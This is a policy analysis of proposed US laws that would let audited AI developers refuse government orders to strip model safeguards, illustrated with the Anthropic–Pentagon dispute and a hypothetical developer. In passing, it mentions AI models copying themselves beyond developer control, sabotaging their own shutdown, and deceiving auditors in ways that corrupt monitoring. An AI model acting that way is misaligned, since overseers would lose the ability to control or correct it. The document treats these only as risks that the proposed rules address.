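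A party-line vote would go the other way in the next Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but that is well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. They may also miss the chance to use the most convenient bill, the renewal of the Defense Production Act. The Act expires on 11 December, before the new members take their seats, and the outgoing Republican House could renew it for years without Liccardo's language. If Congress passes only another short extension, the new majority will write the terms of the next renewal.

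### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The other half of the idea, legal protection in exchange for audits, is older than the Anthropic dispute. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. Joining one would be voluntary. If a developer joined and met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect it from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss) when the harm came from a customer misusing its model. In the earlier example, the hacked hospital could still sue the criminal but would have trouble suing a developer with this protection.

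Ball wants more than one such body so that they compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. He doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers can stay under existing law, and they will if the protection is too weak or the standard too expensive.

Ball matches the protection to what the private body examines. His scheme concentrates on the most serious harms, such as physical injury and loss of property, so it protects developers only from tort claims. If lawmakers added algorithmic bias to the standard, he says, they should add protection from civil rights claims too. If the same principle applied to compulsion orders, a developer could refuse only those that would undo something its auditor had examined. An audit of safeguards against biological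 weapons would support a refusal to remove those safeguards, but would give the developer no additional right to refuse a surveillance contract.

Ball would also certify the company rather than each model, because developers update their models almost weekly and a legal definition of "the model" soon goes out of date. This would suit a compulsion safe harbour quite well, because an order to retrain a model requires the developer to make a new version. A certificate for the current version would not cover the new one, but a certificate for the company's practices could cover both. But Ball leaves out physical systems such as autonomous drones, because he tentatively thinks existing law can handle them.

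Under a liability safe harbour, people harmed by a model lose a defendant with the money to compensate them. The developer also loses a financial reason to do more than its overseer requires. A shield against compulsion orders has neither drawback, provided it is kept separate from liability protection. It could still do harm if the government turned out to be right about needing the model.

Other critics object to the private overseers. BSA, a software industry group, prefers that companies assess themselves, using tools such as impact assessments, and says third-party audits raise concerns that self-assessment does not. Representative Josh Gottheimer, by contrast, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The article also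 warns of a bottleneck, with a handful of qualified firms deciding which developers may compete. A bottleneck would be particularly damaging to a compulsion safe harbour, because developers waiting for an audit would have no protection against an order.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would make legal protection conditional on disclosure instead of an audit. Developers that published technical documents describing their models and the models' limits would be immune from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with the help of AI. The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses can take responsibility for using it. That reasoning does not apply well to a dispute with the Pentagon in which both sides knew what the restrictions were and disagreed about whether they should exist.

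### How California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California came closest to enacting Ball's kind of trade. The first AI version of SB 813, from 2025, would have had the state attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and models that copy themselves beyond the developer's control. Approved organisations would have certified individual models and applications.

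At first, certification gave the developer an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, so the developer could win even if the person suing proved their claim. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the only exception was for harm caused by intentional misconduct.

By May 2025 legislators had weakened this protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In the hospital's lawsuit, the court would have assumed that the developer was careful unless the hospital proved otherwise. Later versions dropped the presumption, and amendments on 24 August 2026 removed a planned state commission on AI standards.

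Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), says that an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. It does not require developers to have one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause probably adds little protection, because developers accused of negligence can usually offer evidence of the care they took anyway. It mainly makes it harder for a judge to exclude evidence of an audit.

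California ended up with an auditing system and almost no safe harbour. The state will designate independent verification organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state and, from 2029, forbids unregistered auditors to carry out covered audits. Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward the deadline for the designation criteria from January 2028 to May 2027.

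None of this could stop a federal compulsion order, because federal law overrides state law. Congress could still use California's verifiers for a compulsion safe harbour instead of building its own auditing system. Each audit report under AB 1405 must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards, which is close to what such a safe harbour would require. But these audits cover controls that a company needs to comply with state law. California does not require developers to refuse work on autonomous weapons, so an auditor could leave out a developer's promise to refuse such work.

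### Audits in exchange for relief from state law

In a March 2025 proposal to the White House for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules. This would have helped a developer whose main worry was complying with fifty sets of regulations. It would not have protected developers from compulsion orders, and it might have made them more dependent on the federal government, which can issue those orders.

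A version of this bargain appears in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Large developers would publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, they would also have to hire independent verification organisations under a licensing system run by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The audits would take place twice a year. The draft's liability shield protected the verifiers rather than developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

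The Great American AI Act would instead have exempted developers from state laws on how they build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the exemption. States could still regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) includes, among the laws the Act might override, three state laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

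A developer that failed Ball's standard would lose its own protection. The draft would instead exempt the whole industry from the state laws, including developers that did badly in their audits, because Congress would have replaced those laws with federal duties. The draft would therefore have to rely on the threat of fines, rather than the loss of protection, to keep developers careful.

The sponsors then split the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Trahan's office says the act would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

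The FRONTIER Act would set stricter requirements for larger developers. Amuse on X describes annual independent audits that would check whether large developers follow their own published safety policies. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge continuously whether their policies are good enough. A developer counts as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

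Supporters like that the bill leaves technical standards to the verifiers. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this lets the rules keep up with the models. Fathom (2026), the non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, points out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom also wants officials to have more ways to make a company fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent.

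By November, Politico had reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would give developers less relief from state law, overriding only laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also extend incident reporting and add mandatory audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

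California's legislators had done much the same with SB 813, keeping the auditors while cutting back what developers got for using them. If very large developers must have an audit anyway, Congress does not need to offer them immunity from compulsion as a reward for it. But most of what a compulsion safe harbour needs would already be in place, because the verifiers would exist and the biggest developers would already be using them.

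### What joining the two halves would involve

Liccardo supports both protection and audits, but he does not seem to have proposed making either a condition of the other. In March he asked for protection from agencies without requiring an audit. In September he told a reporter that both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing, and he urged Congress to finish Obernolte's legislation.

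The FRONTIER Act would create a conflict that could lead Congress to connect audits with protection from compulsion. Suppose a verifier approves a developer's safeguards against biological misuse, and the government then orders the developer to train them away. The developer could face daily fines if it obeyed, and its executives could face prison if it refused. The immunity in section 707 of the Defense Production Act would probably make obeying the safer choice. Congress could reverse that with about the smallest possible compulsion safe harbour, by adding a sentence to the FRONTIER Act that makes the verified safety policy prevail over the order.

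Such a safe harbour would protect only some of what Anthropic was defending. The verifiers would judge whether a policy keeps catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and analysing purchased data about Americans is not obviously a catastrophic risk. If Congress followed Ball's principle of matching protection to the audit, Anthropic could have kept its safeguards against biological weapons and still lost the dispute over surveillance. Lawmakers could let the certificate protect every limit in an audited policy, but it would then make lawful many refusals that had little to do with the audit.

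A small company with one specialised model might never need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act, so the scheme might not protect it, even though it probably couldn't resist the Pentagon for as long as Anthropic could. To protect such companies, the scheme would have to let them volunteer for the full assessment, which some could not afford.

Amuse on X describes a new Commerce Department official who would license the verifiers. The choice of department also looks awkward, because Commerce handles most allocation orders under the Defense Production Act. It could be issuing an order to a developer while deciding whether the developer's verifier keeps its licence. A government determined to get a model could then threaten the verifier instead of the developer.

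Neither set of proposals had to settle whether, in principle, protection from compulsion should depend on an audit. If it is wrong for an official to make a company build something dangerous, it seems wrong even if the company has no certificate. Liccardo's amendment fits this view. A compulsion safe harbour makes more sense as a compromise about trust. Congress may be unwilling to let every supplier refuse the armed forces, but willing to let a few do so after somebody has checked that they take safety seriously. This would also partly answer Davidson, since Congress could let a verifier judge which safeguards are reasonable instead of deciding that in a committee hearing.

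### Who should decide what the military may do

The objection most likely to defeat any such bill is that elected governments should decide how to use their armed forces. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. If each supplier may add its own limits to a lawful operation, what the military can do will depend partly on which company won the contract. A safe harbour is arguably worse than an ordinary refusal to sell, because the government could not override it in an emergency. It also gives an unelected private auditor a say.

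Liccardo answers that a promise to "follow the law" means little when "there is no law". He told the committee that Congress had failed for decades to pass a basic data privacy statute, and that existing law was years behind the technology. Amodei had made the same point about surveillance, where it is somewhat persuasive. But gaps in the law don't show that suppliers should set the rules. Congress may have left a practice alone because members wanted to allow it, and a developer is no more entitled than a general to guess what Congress would have said.

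A developer's defenders can also say that refusing to sell is not a veto. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours of dropping Anthropic. As long as the government has an alternative, a refusal only delays it and perhaps leaves it with a worse product, and elected officials still decide what the military does. This argument is weaker if only one company can do the job, or if every leading developer adopts the same limits. A safe harbour could encourage developers to adopt the same limits, since they would likely copy wording that a verifier had already approved. The government might then be unable to buy a capability that Congress had never banned.

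The better reply, on balance, is that Congress would have to enact the safe harbour. Congress gave the president the power to compel suppliers and can attach exceptions to it. Liccardo reminded the committee that the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952. If Congress passed the safe harbour, the dispute would be between two elected branches, the legislature and the executive, over how far the executive may compel private companies.

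This reply works only if Congress knows what it is protecting. If a statute protected any limit in a developer's audited policy, companies could choose the limits after it passed, and legislators might find that they had protected a refusal to support a war they had authorised. Congress could prevent this by listing the protected limits in the statute, such as safeguards against mass-casualty weapons and tests that a system must pass before it controls lethal force. The protection would be narrower but much easier to defend on democratic grounds.

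Liccardo's comparison with the builder of a fighter jet supports a list of this kind. The manufacturer knows things about the jet's failures that the buyer does not, so its warnings about reliability carry authority, but it has no special knowledge of which wars the country should fight. Similarly, an AI developer's expertise supports a refusal to let an unreliable model choose targets much more than it supports a refusal based on the developer's view of civil liberties.

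### Letting Congress set the limits itself

If Congress is going to name acceptable limits, it could impose them on the government directly instead of relying on developers and auditors. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act and a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand take this approach to military AI. Similar provisions could go into the defence authorisation bill, which Congress normally passes every year.

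A statutory ban looks like the better remedy for the two restrictions at the centre of the Anthropic dispute. If Congress made mass surveillance of Americans with AI unlawful, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, and Anthropic would not have needed to insist on that restriction. The ban would apply to every supplier, including those with no objection to surveillance, and to software the Pentagon wrote itself. It would also fully answer the democratic objection, because elected legislators would have set the limit.

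It would be hard to enact, however. A president who thinks the limits constrain him too much can veto them, and the new Democratic majorities could not override the veto without Republican votes. The defence bill is harder for him to veto, but others want to attach their own provisions to it. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers spent November trying to add restrictions on AI chip exports to this year's version, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House. A provision on military uses of AI would have to compete with such proposals for space and attention.

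Enforcement is another weakness. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have reported a violation. Congress would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers or its own oversight to detect one. A safeguard trained into the model limits its behaviour even when no one is watching, although a determined user can sometimes get around it.

Limits on how the government may use a model would not protect such a safeguard from a compulsion order either. The government might want a model that will discuss dangerous pathogens in detail for a lawful purpose, such as helping military scientists develop defences. The developer might reasonably fear that someone would steal the altered model and use it to make a weapon. A statute banning biological attacks would not address that fear, because the government would not be planning one. The developer would need protection from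 the order to produce the altered model.

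## How a compulsion safe harbour would work, step by step

Anyone drafting a compulsion safe harbour would have to borrow its parts from related bills and proposals. A hypothetical case makes it easier to see the drawbacks of the choices involved at every step.

A hypothetical developer, Calder, sells a general-purpose model to businesses and government agencies. Its safety policy bars customers from letting the model fire weapons without a person's approval and from using it to compile profiles of Americans from purchased data. Calder has also trained the model to refuse to direct a weapon until a person confirms the target. It has done no such training for profiling, because a request to summarise someone's purchases looks much the same whether it comes from a lender or a mass surveillance programme.

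The government then sends Calder two orders on the Pentagon's behalf. The first requires Calder to supply the existing model without the two contract terms. The second, sent a month later, requires Calder to retrain the model so that it no longer waits for a person to confirm the target.

### Filing the policy and auditing it

Calder would first file its policy, and the statute would have to specify how much of the filing is public. Agencies need to know what limits the policy sets before they buy, but publishing how the safeguards work could help attackers. Calder could publish the limits and show the technical details only to its auditor.

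The statute also needs a cut-off date, or Calder could add a third ban the day after an order arrived. Congress could protect only terms that an auditor had approved before the order, or only those approved at least 90 days before. The 90-day rule would make it harder for a developer to add a ban just to refuse an order it expects, but it would also delay protection for a ban that responds to a newly discovered danger. Requiring approval before the order is probably enough, since an audit takes time anyway.

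The scheme would do little for developers that publish their models' weights. Ball notes that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. If Calder had published its weights, the Pentagon could retrain the model itself and would not need the second order.

The auditor could check only that Calder follows its policy, or could also judge whether each limit in the policy reduces a risk. Checking only compliance is cheaper, but the auditor would then approve a self-serving limit, such as a ban on customers who also buy from a rival. Judging each limit would filter that out, but it would give the auditor, a private firm, a say in what the armed forces may buy.

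*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors do both for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor security, and social effects such as addiction. Calder's weapons limit fits under unintended behaviour, because the model might pick the wrong target. The profiling limit is harder to place, since a lawful government programme is not obviously misuse. An auditor might approve the first limit and give no opinion on the second.

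Congress would also have to decide how thorough the audit must be. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. A statute that required the third level would therefore protect no developers for now. Accepting the lowest level would protect more developers, but the audits would rely more heavily on what developers tell the auditor.

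### Recognising the result

A private audit report has no legal force until the government gives it some. Congress could make the protection automatic once a licensed auditor signs a certificate, or it could require an agency to approve each certificate, which would let the agency block protection by doing nothing.

In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, from June 2026, Ball argues that the administration had in effect started licensing frontier model releases without knowing what a developer must do to qualify. He expected it to refuse every request until a standard existed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Great American AI Act draft would have put in charge of licensing verifiers, was poorly equipped to write one. Officials had fired its new head within days, and its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period.

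It would help if the certificate took effect after 60 days unless the agency gave written reasons against it. An understaffed agency would then let weak audits through, but it could reduce that risk by supervising the auditors instead of rereading every report. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

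The audits may come before the safe harbour. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment in September that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the arrangement is self-regulatory, so passing such an audit would not give a company a legal right to refuse a compulsion order.

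### Which terms the protection covers

Calder may have only six hours to answer the first order, so it would need to be able to invoke the protection just by sending a notice that names the certificate and the limit at stake. The statute should also require the order to identify every limit it would remove. Otherwise an official could attach a new contract and leave Calder to find the missing clauses. A public register of certificates would let defence contractors check whether Calder held one before they passed a priority rating down to it.

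If the protection covered every term in the audited policy, Calder could keep both of its limits, along with any others the auditor had approved. If it covered only restrictions Congress had listed, Calder could keep the weapons limit if autonomous weapons were on the list, but would have no special protection for the profiling limit unless surveillance were also listed. A list is easier to defend politically, but it goes out of date. Congress could let an agency add categories but not remove them.

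The list would have to be in the statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the pending long-term renewal of the Defense Production Act, would let agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. If the list were only in a regulation, an agency could waive it when Calder needed it.

### How strong the protection is

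Absolute protection would be the simplest to apply. If Calder held a valid certificate and the order would remove a covered limit, Calder could refuse the same day. The government could not enforce the order, even if it badly needed the model, unless the statute included an override.

Under a presumption, Calder's refusal would be lawful unless the government proved otherwise. It could do so by showing that Calder had already broken its own policy, or that the need was grave and no other supplier could meet it. This would allow for real military need, but Calder could not be sure of winning.

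A right to a hearing is weaker still, because Calder would have to obey if it lost, but it would be more than Anthropic got before its designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had given the company due process by promptly notifying it of the exclusion and letting it contest the decision. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. A hearing before compliance would make bluffing harder, because an official who has to state reasons on the record may be less willing to threaten an order he cannot justify.

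The presumption looks like the best of these, provided a developer can rely on it without risking prison. If Calder refused in good faith and a court later ruled that the limit was not covered, its executives could face prosecution for the weeks between the refusal and the ruling. The DPA Modernization Act would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. Most executives would obey at once, so the presumption would have little effect. Congress could excuse any good-faith refusal up to the day of the ruling. Developers could then delay without penalty, so the statute would also need short deadlines for filing and deciding the case.

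### Who decides, and whether the order waits

The department that issued the order could decide quickly and already has access to the secret facts, but it would be judging its own demand. Congress could instead give the decision to a court, or to outside assessors, as Australia does for some demands on communications companies.

The statute would have to tell the court to decide afresh whether the model is necessary, and put the burden of proof on the government. Court review is not enough if the statute tells judges to defer. Under FASCSA, Hegseth had to determine that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Anthropic disputed that finding, and the court rejected the challenge, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Calder could expect the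 same result if a safe harbour gave way whenever a secretary "determined" that the model was necessary.

A judge can decide part of the dispute without classified facts, by comparing the order with the policy to see whether it removes an audited limit. Classified evidence matters when the government argues that it needs the model for a particular operation. The judge could read that evidence in private, but Calder could not answer evidence it had not seen. Lawyers with security clearances could answer for it. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a small developer could not wait for an order to arrive before starting the process. A standing panel of cleared lawyers would solve this at modest cost, although judges might still be reluctant to question a general's judgment about urgency.

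Whether an order waits for the ruling should depend on how easily a court could undo its effects. If Calder supplied the model without its two contract terms and then won, the court could restore the terms, though it could not undo what the Pentagon had done in the meantime. Retraining would produce a new model, which a court could order the Pentagon to delete, but the court would struggle to confirm that no copy survived. A retraining order should therefore always wait for the ruling, while an order to supply the model without the terms could take effect provisionally if the government showed urgency.

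Anthropic has suggested a similar sequence for stopping dangerous model releases. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company's unpublished draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a release, it could reasonably have to do the same before making a developer remove a safeguard.

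### An emergency override

Suppose Calder's model were the only one compatible with a missile-defence system, and an attack had begun. Few members of Congress would vote for a safe harbour that gave the president no way to deal with such an emergency.

The quickest override is a presidential declaration, but it leaves the decision to the person who wants the model. An emergency condition can also fail to cover the orders it is meant to limit. The DPA Modernization Act bill puts its requirement of a declared emergency in a subsection about controlling the distribution of materials in the civilian market, so the requirement may not apply to an order aimed at a single developer. If so, it would have been a weaker check on Hegseth than it first appears.

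The bill takes a better approach to its one-year limit on civilian-market controls, which only the president can extend, and only by reporting to Congress. A safe harbour could similarly let the president personally suspend a contractual limit for 30 days, and the suspension would then end unless Congress voted to continue it. The president could use the model when needed, and legislators would have to take responsibility for any suspension longer than 30 days.

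A thirty-day limit would offer little protection against retraining, because the altered model would still exist afterwards. An override for the second order should therefore require a judge's approval in advance. This would delay the military, perhaps by a few days. Retraining and testing a model is already slow, so the delay would usually matter less than for the first order.

### Punishing the refusal by other means

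If Calder won in court, the Pentagon could designate it a supply-chain risk the following week. The certificate might help the Pentagon do so, because Calder's audited policy would document that the company was willing to refuse and that its safeguards worked. According to MeriTalk, Judge Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical system might "fail to engage".

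Showing that it could not tamper with a model already in use would not help Calder either. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could do so, and that the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of most developers.

*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. A safe harbour could at least stop an agency from citing a protected refusal as grounds for a designation, but officials could get around this by giving another reason. Congress could go further and presume retaliation whenever an agency took action against a developer within six months of the developer's refusal, unless the agency proved it had an independent reason. Even an agency with a genuine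 worry, such as evidence that someone had tampered with Calder's updates, would then have to defend itself in court. It should be able to exclude the updates while the case continued.

### Keeping and losing the certificate

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

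This makes sense for an audit that tells customers whether a model is safe, but with a safe harbour, Calder could lose its protection on the day it released an update, and the Pentagon could time an order for that day. Congress could base the developer's rights on its last valid audit and allow, say, 60 days for a new review. Calder would then stay protected during those 60 days even if the update made its model less safe. If a serious incident happened in that time, a court or the auditor could suspend the certificate early. The department seeking the model should not have that power.

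Exceptions that Calder chooses to make should count against it. If it let one agency use the model for profiling, it would have a weak claim to refuse the same use to the next agency, though it could keep its weapons limit. Exceptions that the government forced on it should not count. Otherwise, Calder might provisionally obey a first order and lose its protection against a second because it no longer followed its audited policy.

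### Orders to restrict or shut down a model

Suppose somebody finds a way round Calder's safeguards against cyberattacks, and the government orders the company to suspend the model. A safe harbour that covered every compulsion order would let Calder refuse.

The government has already given a similar order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back after 19 days. Anthropic said other models already had the capability in question, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed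 in an open letter. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to create a clear, public process for such orders. That process would address mistaken shutdowns without letting audited developers ignore justified ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the text of H.R. 9917, would let the secretary of homeland security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident", such as the model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing ten deaths through behaviour nobody intended. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced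 the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), and Congress has not passed it.

It is sensible to make a developer obey an order to stop running a model first and contest it later, because a delay would leave a possibly dangerous model running. Delaying an order to retrain a model leaves the safeguard in place, so the safe harbour's text has to set a separate procedure for each kind of order.

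Congress could write a test based on what the model would be able or allowed to do after the developer obeyed the order. If the order would permit something the audited policy forbids, the safe harbour applies. If it would only limit what the model does or who can use it, the developer has to comply.

Some orders would require a developer both to suspend one version of a model and to restore another. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions moving users to an earlier version, and Calder's earlier version might not wait for a person to confirm a target. In that case, Calder should have to suspend the current version at once but be able to contest the demand to restore the earlier one.

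The bill's definition of a loss of control creates a less obvious problem, because it includes a model behaving "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes setting. If a Pentagon operator told Calder's model to fire and it asked for confirmation, an official could call that a covered incident. Calder would answer that it intended the refusal, but the definition also mentions the operator's intentions. The secretary could then order any "proportionate" action, since the bill's list of actions is not exhaustive, and might claim that this included retraining. Congress would have to prevent this use of the definition too, for instance by stating that a refusal the developer intended and disclosed is not an incident.

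### The case under three versions of the law

The result for Calder depends on how these choices combine. Suppose Congress has listed limits on autonomous and mass-casualty weapons, but not on surveillance.

| Design choice | Narrow version | Middling version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits covered | Listed limits trained into the model | Listed limits, whether trained in or contractual | Every term in the audited policy |
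| Strength | A hearing before compliance | A presumption that refusal is lawful | Absolute |
| Does the order wait? | For ten days | Until a court rules, except for urgent supply | Calder need never comply |
| Override | The president | The president for 30 days, then Congress; a judge first for retraining | None |
| Retaliation | Allowed | No designation for a protected refusal | No penalty of any kind |
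| Shutdown orders | Calder must obey | Calder must obey | Calder may refuse |

The narrow version would not protect Calder from the first order, which removes only contract terms. Calder could still argue that its limits are regular terms of sale, but it would probably supply the model under protest and sue. It would get a hearing on the second order within ten days, where it could present its auditor's evidence about how often the model picks the wrong target. If the official was not persuaded, Calder would have to start retraining or find a judge willing to stop the order. It would have gained a short delay and a written record that could help in court, but the Pentagon could still blacklist it afterwards.

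Under the broad version, Calder could refuse both orders on the day they arrived without giving a reason. It could also refuse because of a term unrelated to safety, if its auditor had approved that term. Even in a war, the government could not lawfully obtain the retrained model from Calder unless Congress changed the statute. Calder could also keep running the flawed model after the government had ordered its suspension.

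The middle version treats the two limits in the first order differently. Calder could keep the weapons limit unless the government overcame the presumption or the president used his 30 days. Calder would have to defend the profiling limit under existing law, probably after supplying the model without it. The second order would wait while the government tried to persuade a judge that it needed a model that fires without confirmation, and that neither another supplier nor a human operator could meet the need, which would be hard to show outside an emergency. The Pentagon could stop buying from Calder, but it could not designate the company for the refusal. This version seems the most workable of the three, although it would have protected only one of the two limits Anthropic was defending, unless Congress had put surveillance on the list.

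## What an audit of a safety policy can verify

Every version of Calder's safe harbour starts with an auditor's certificate, which might record that Calder's policy exists, that Calder follows it, that it is adequate to the risk, or that the deployed model behaves as the policy says. A developer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Calder might follow a weak policy exactly, or write an excellent one and sell a model that occasionally fires without waiting for confirmation.

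### Four findings and the evidence each needs

An auditor needs little more than a dated copy to confirm that a policy exists, and the date also shows whether Calder adopted its limits before receiving a compulsion order.

An auditor checking whether Calder follows its policy has to interview the staff involved and needs records that outsiders rarely see, such as release checklists, incident reports and notes of decisions. If the policy requires a test before each release, the auditor can check whether anyone ran it and what happened when a model failed. Compliance with contract terms is harder to check in military work. An auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic's contract banned mass surveillance but, like Anthropic, could not have seen whether the Pentagon respected the ban.

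To judge whether a safety policy is adequate, an auditor has to estimate how likely a harm is and how far the safeguards reduce it, then decide how much of the remaining risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. Brundage and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems, and that existing laws mostly require companies only to have some kind of safety policy. An auditor who calls a policy adequate therefore has to set much of the standard used to judge it.

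To check behaviour, testers could ask Calder's model thousands of times, under various pretexts, to direct a weapon without confirmation, and count how often it complies. They also have to confirm that the customer runs the same model they tested. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved system, since a version built for a government agency may have different guardrails. A clean result for Calder's commercial model might be weak evidence about the version on Pentagon computers, and an auditor might need the Pentagon's permission to examine that version.

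A safe harbour would use each audit finding for a different purpose. Proof that the policy exists establishes which limits are protected. Evidence that the company follows the policy gives Congress a reason to trust it with a right to refuse. Behavioural evidence matters most for safeguards trained into a model, because it shows whether an order would remove a safeguard that works. A finding that the policy is adequate would be the strongest justification for putting a private limit ahead of a general's request, but it is also the hardest finding to make. If Congress listed the protected limits in the statute, it would make most of that judgement itself, and the auditor could keep to questions for which there is evidence.

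### How deep the auditor goes

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to trust the company. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, through queries, with some filters switched off; documents the company supplies | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
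| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars annually | All models, data and decisions, as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars annually | The same, plus tamper-evident hardware records and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

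The lowest level is probably not enough for a compulsion safe harbour. Auditors at that level take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between its documents and its practice. A certificate would show only that Calder had a policy and that its model showed no alarming behaviour over a few weeks. The second level is the first at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, for example by repeating some of the company's own tests. Brundage and colleagues expected second-level audits to become possible in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets.

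Second-level auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Business customers can usually accept that assumption, but an official who regards the developer as "a hostile party", as Emil Michael regarded Anthropic, has no reason to. The highest level of audit is meant for such mistrust. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty, but nobody can carry it out yet. So a certificate might persuade a judge or a member of Congress but not the Pentagon.

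Brundage and colleagues also recommend a safe harbour, but for auditors and outside researchers rather than developers. It would protect an auditor from being sued by a company over a critical report, and a researcher from losing their account after finding a flaw, provided they disclosed problems responsibly, did not take or misuse sensitive information, and followed established good practice. It should not leave a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The safe harbour would make certificates more credible, because an auditor could refuse one without fearing a lawsuit.

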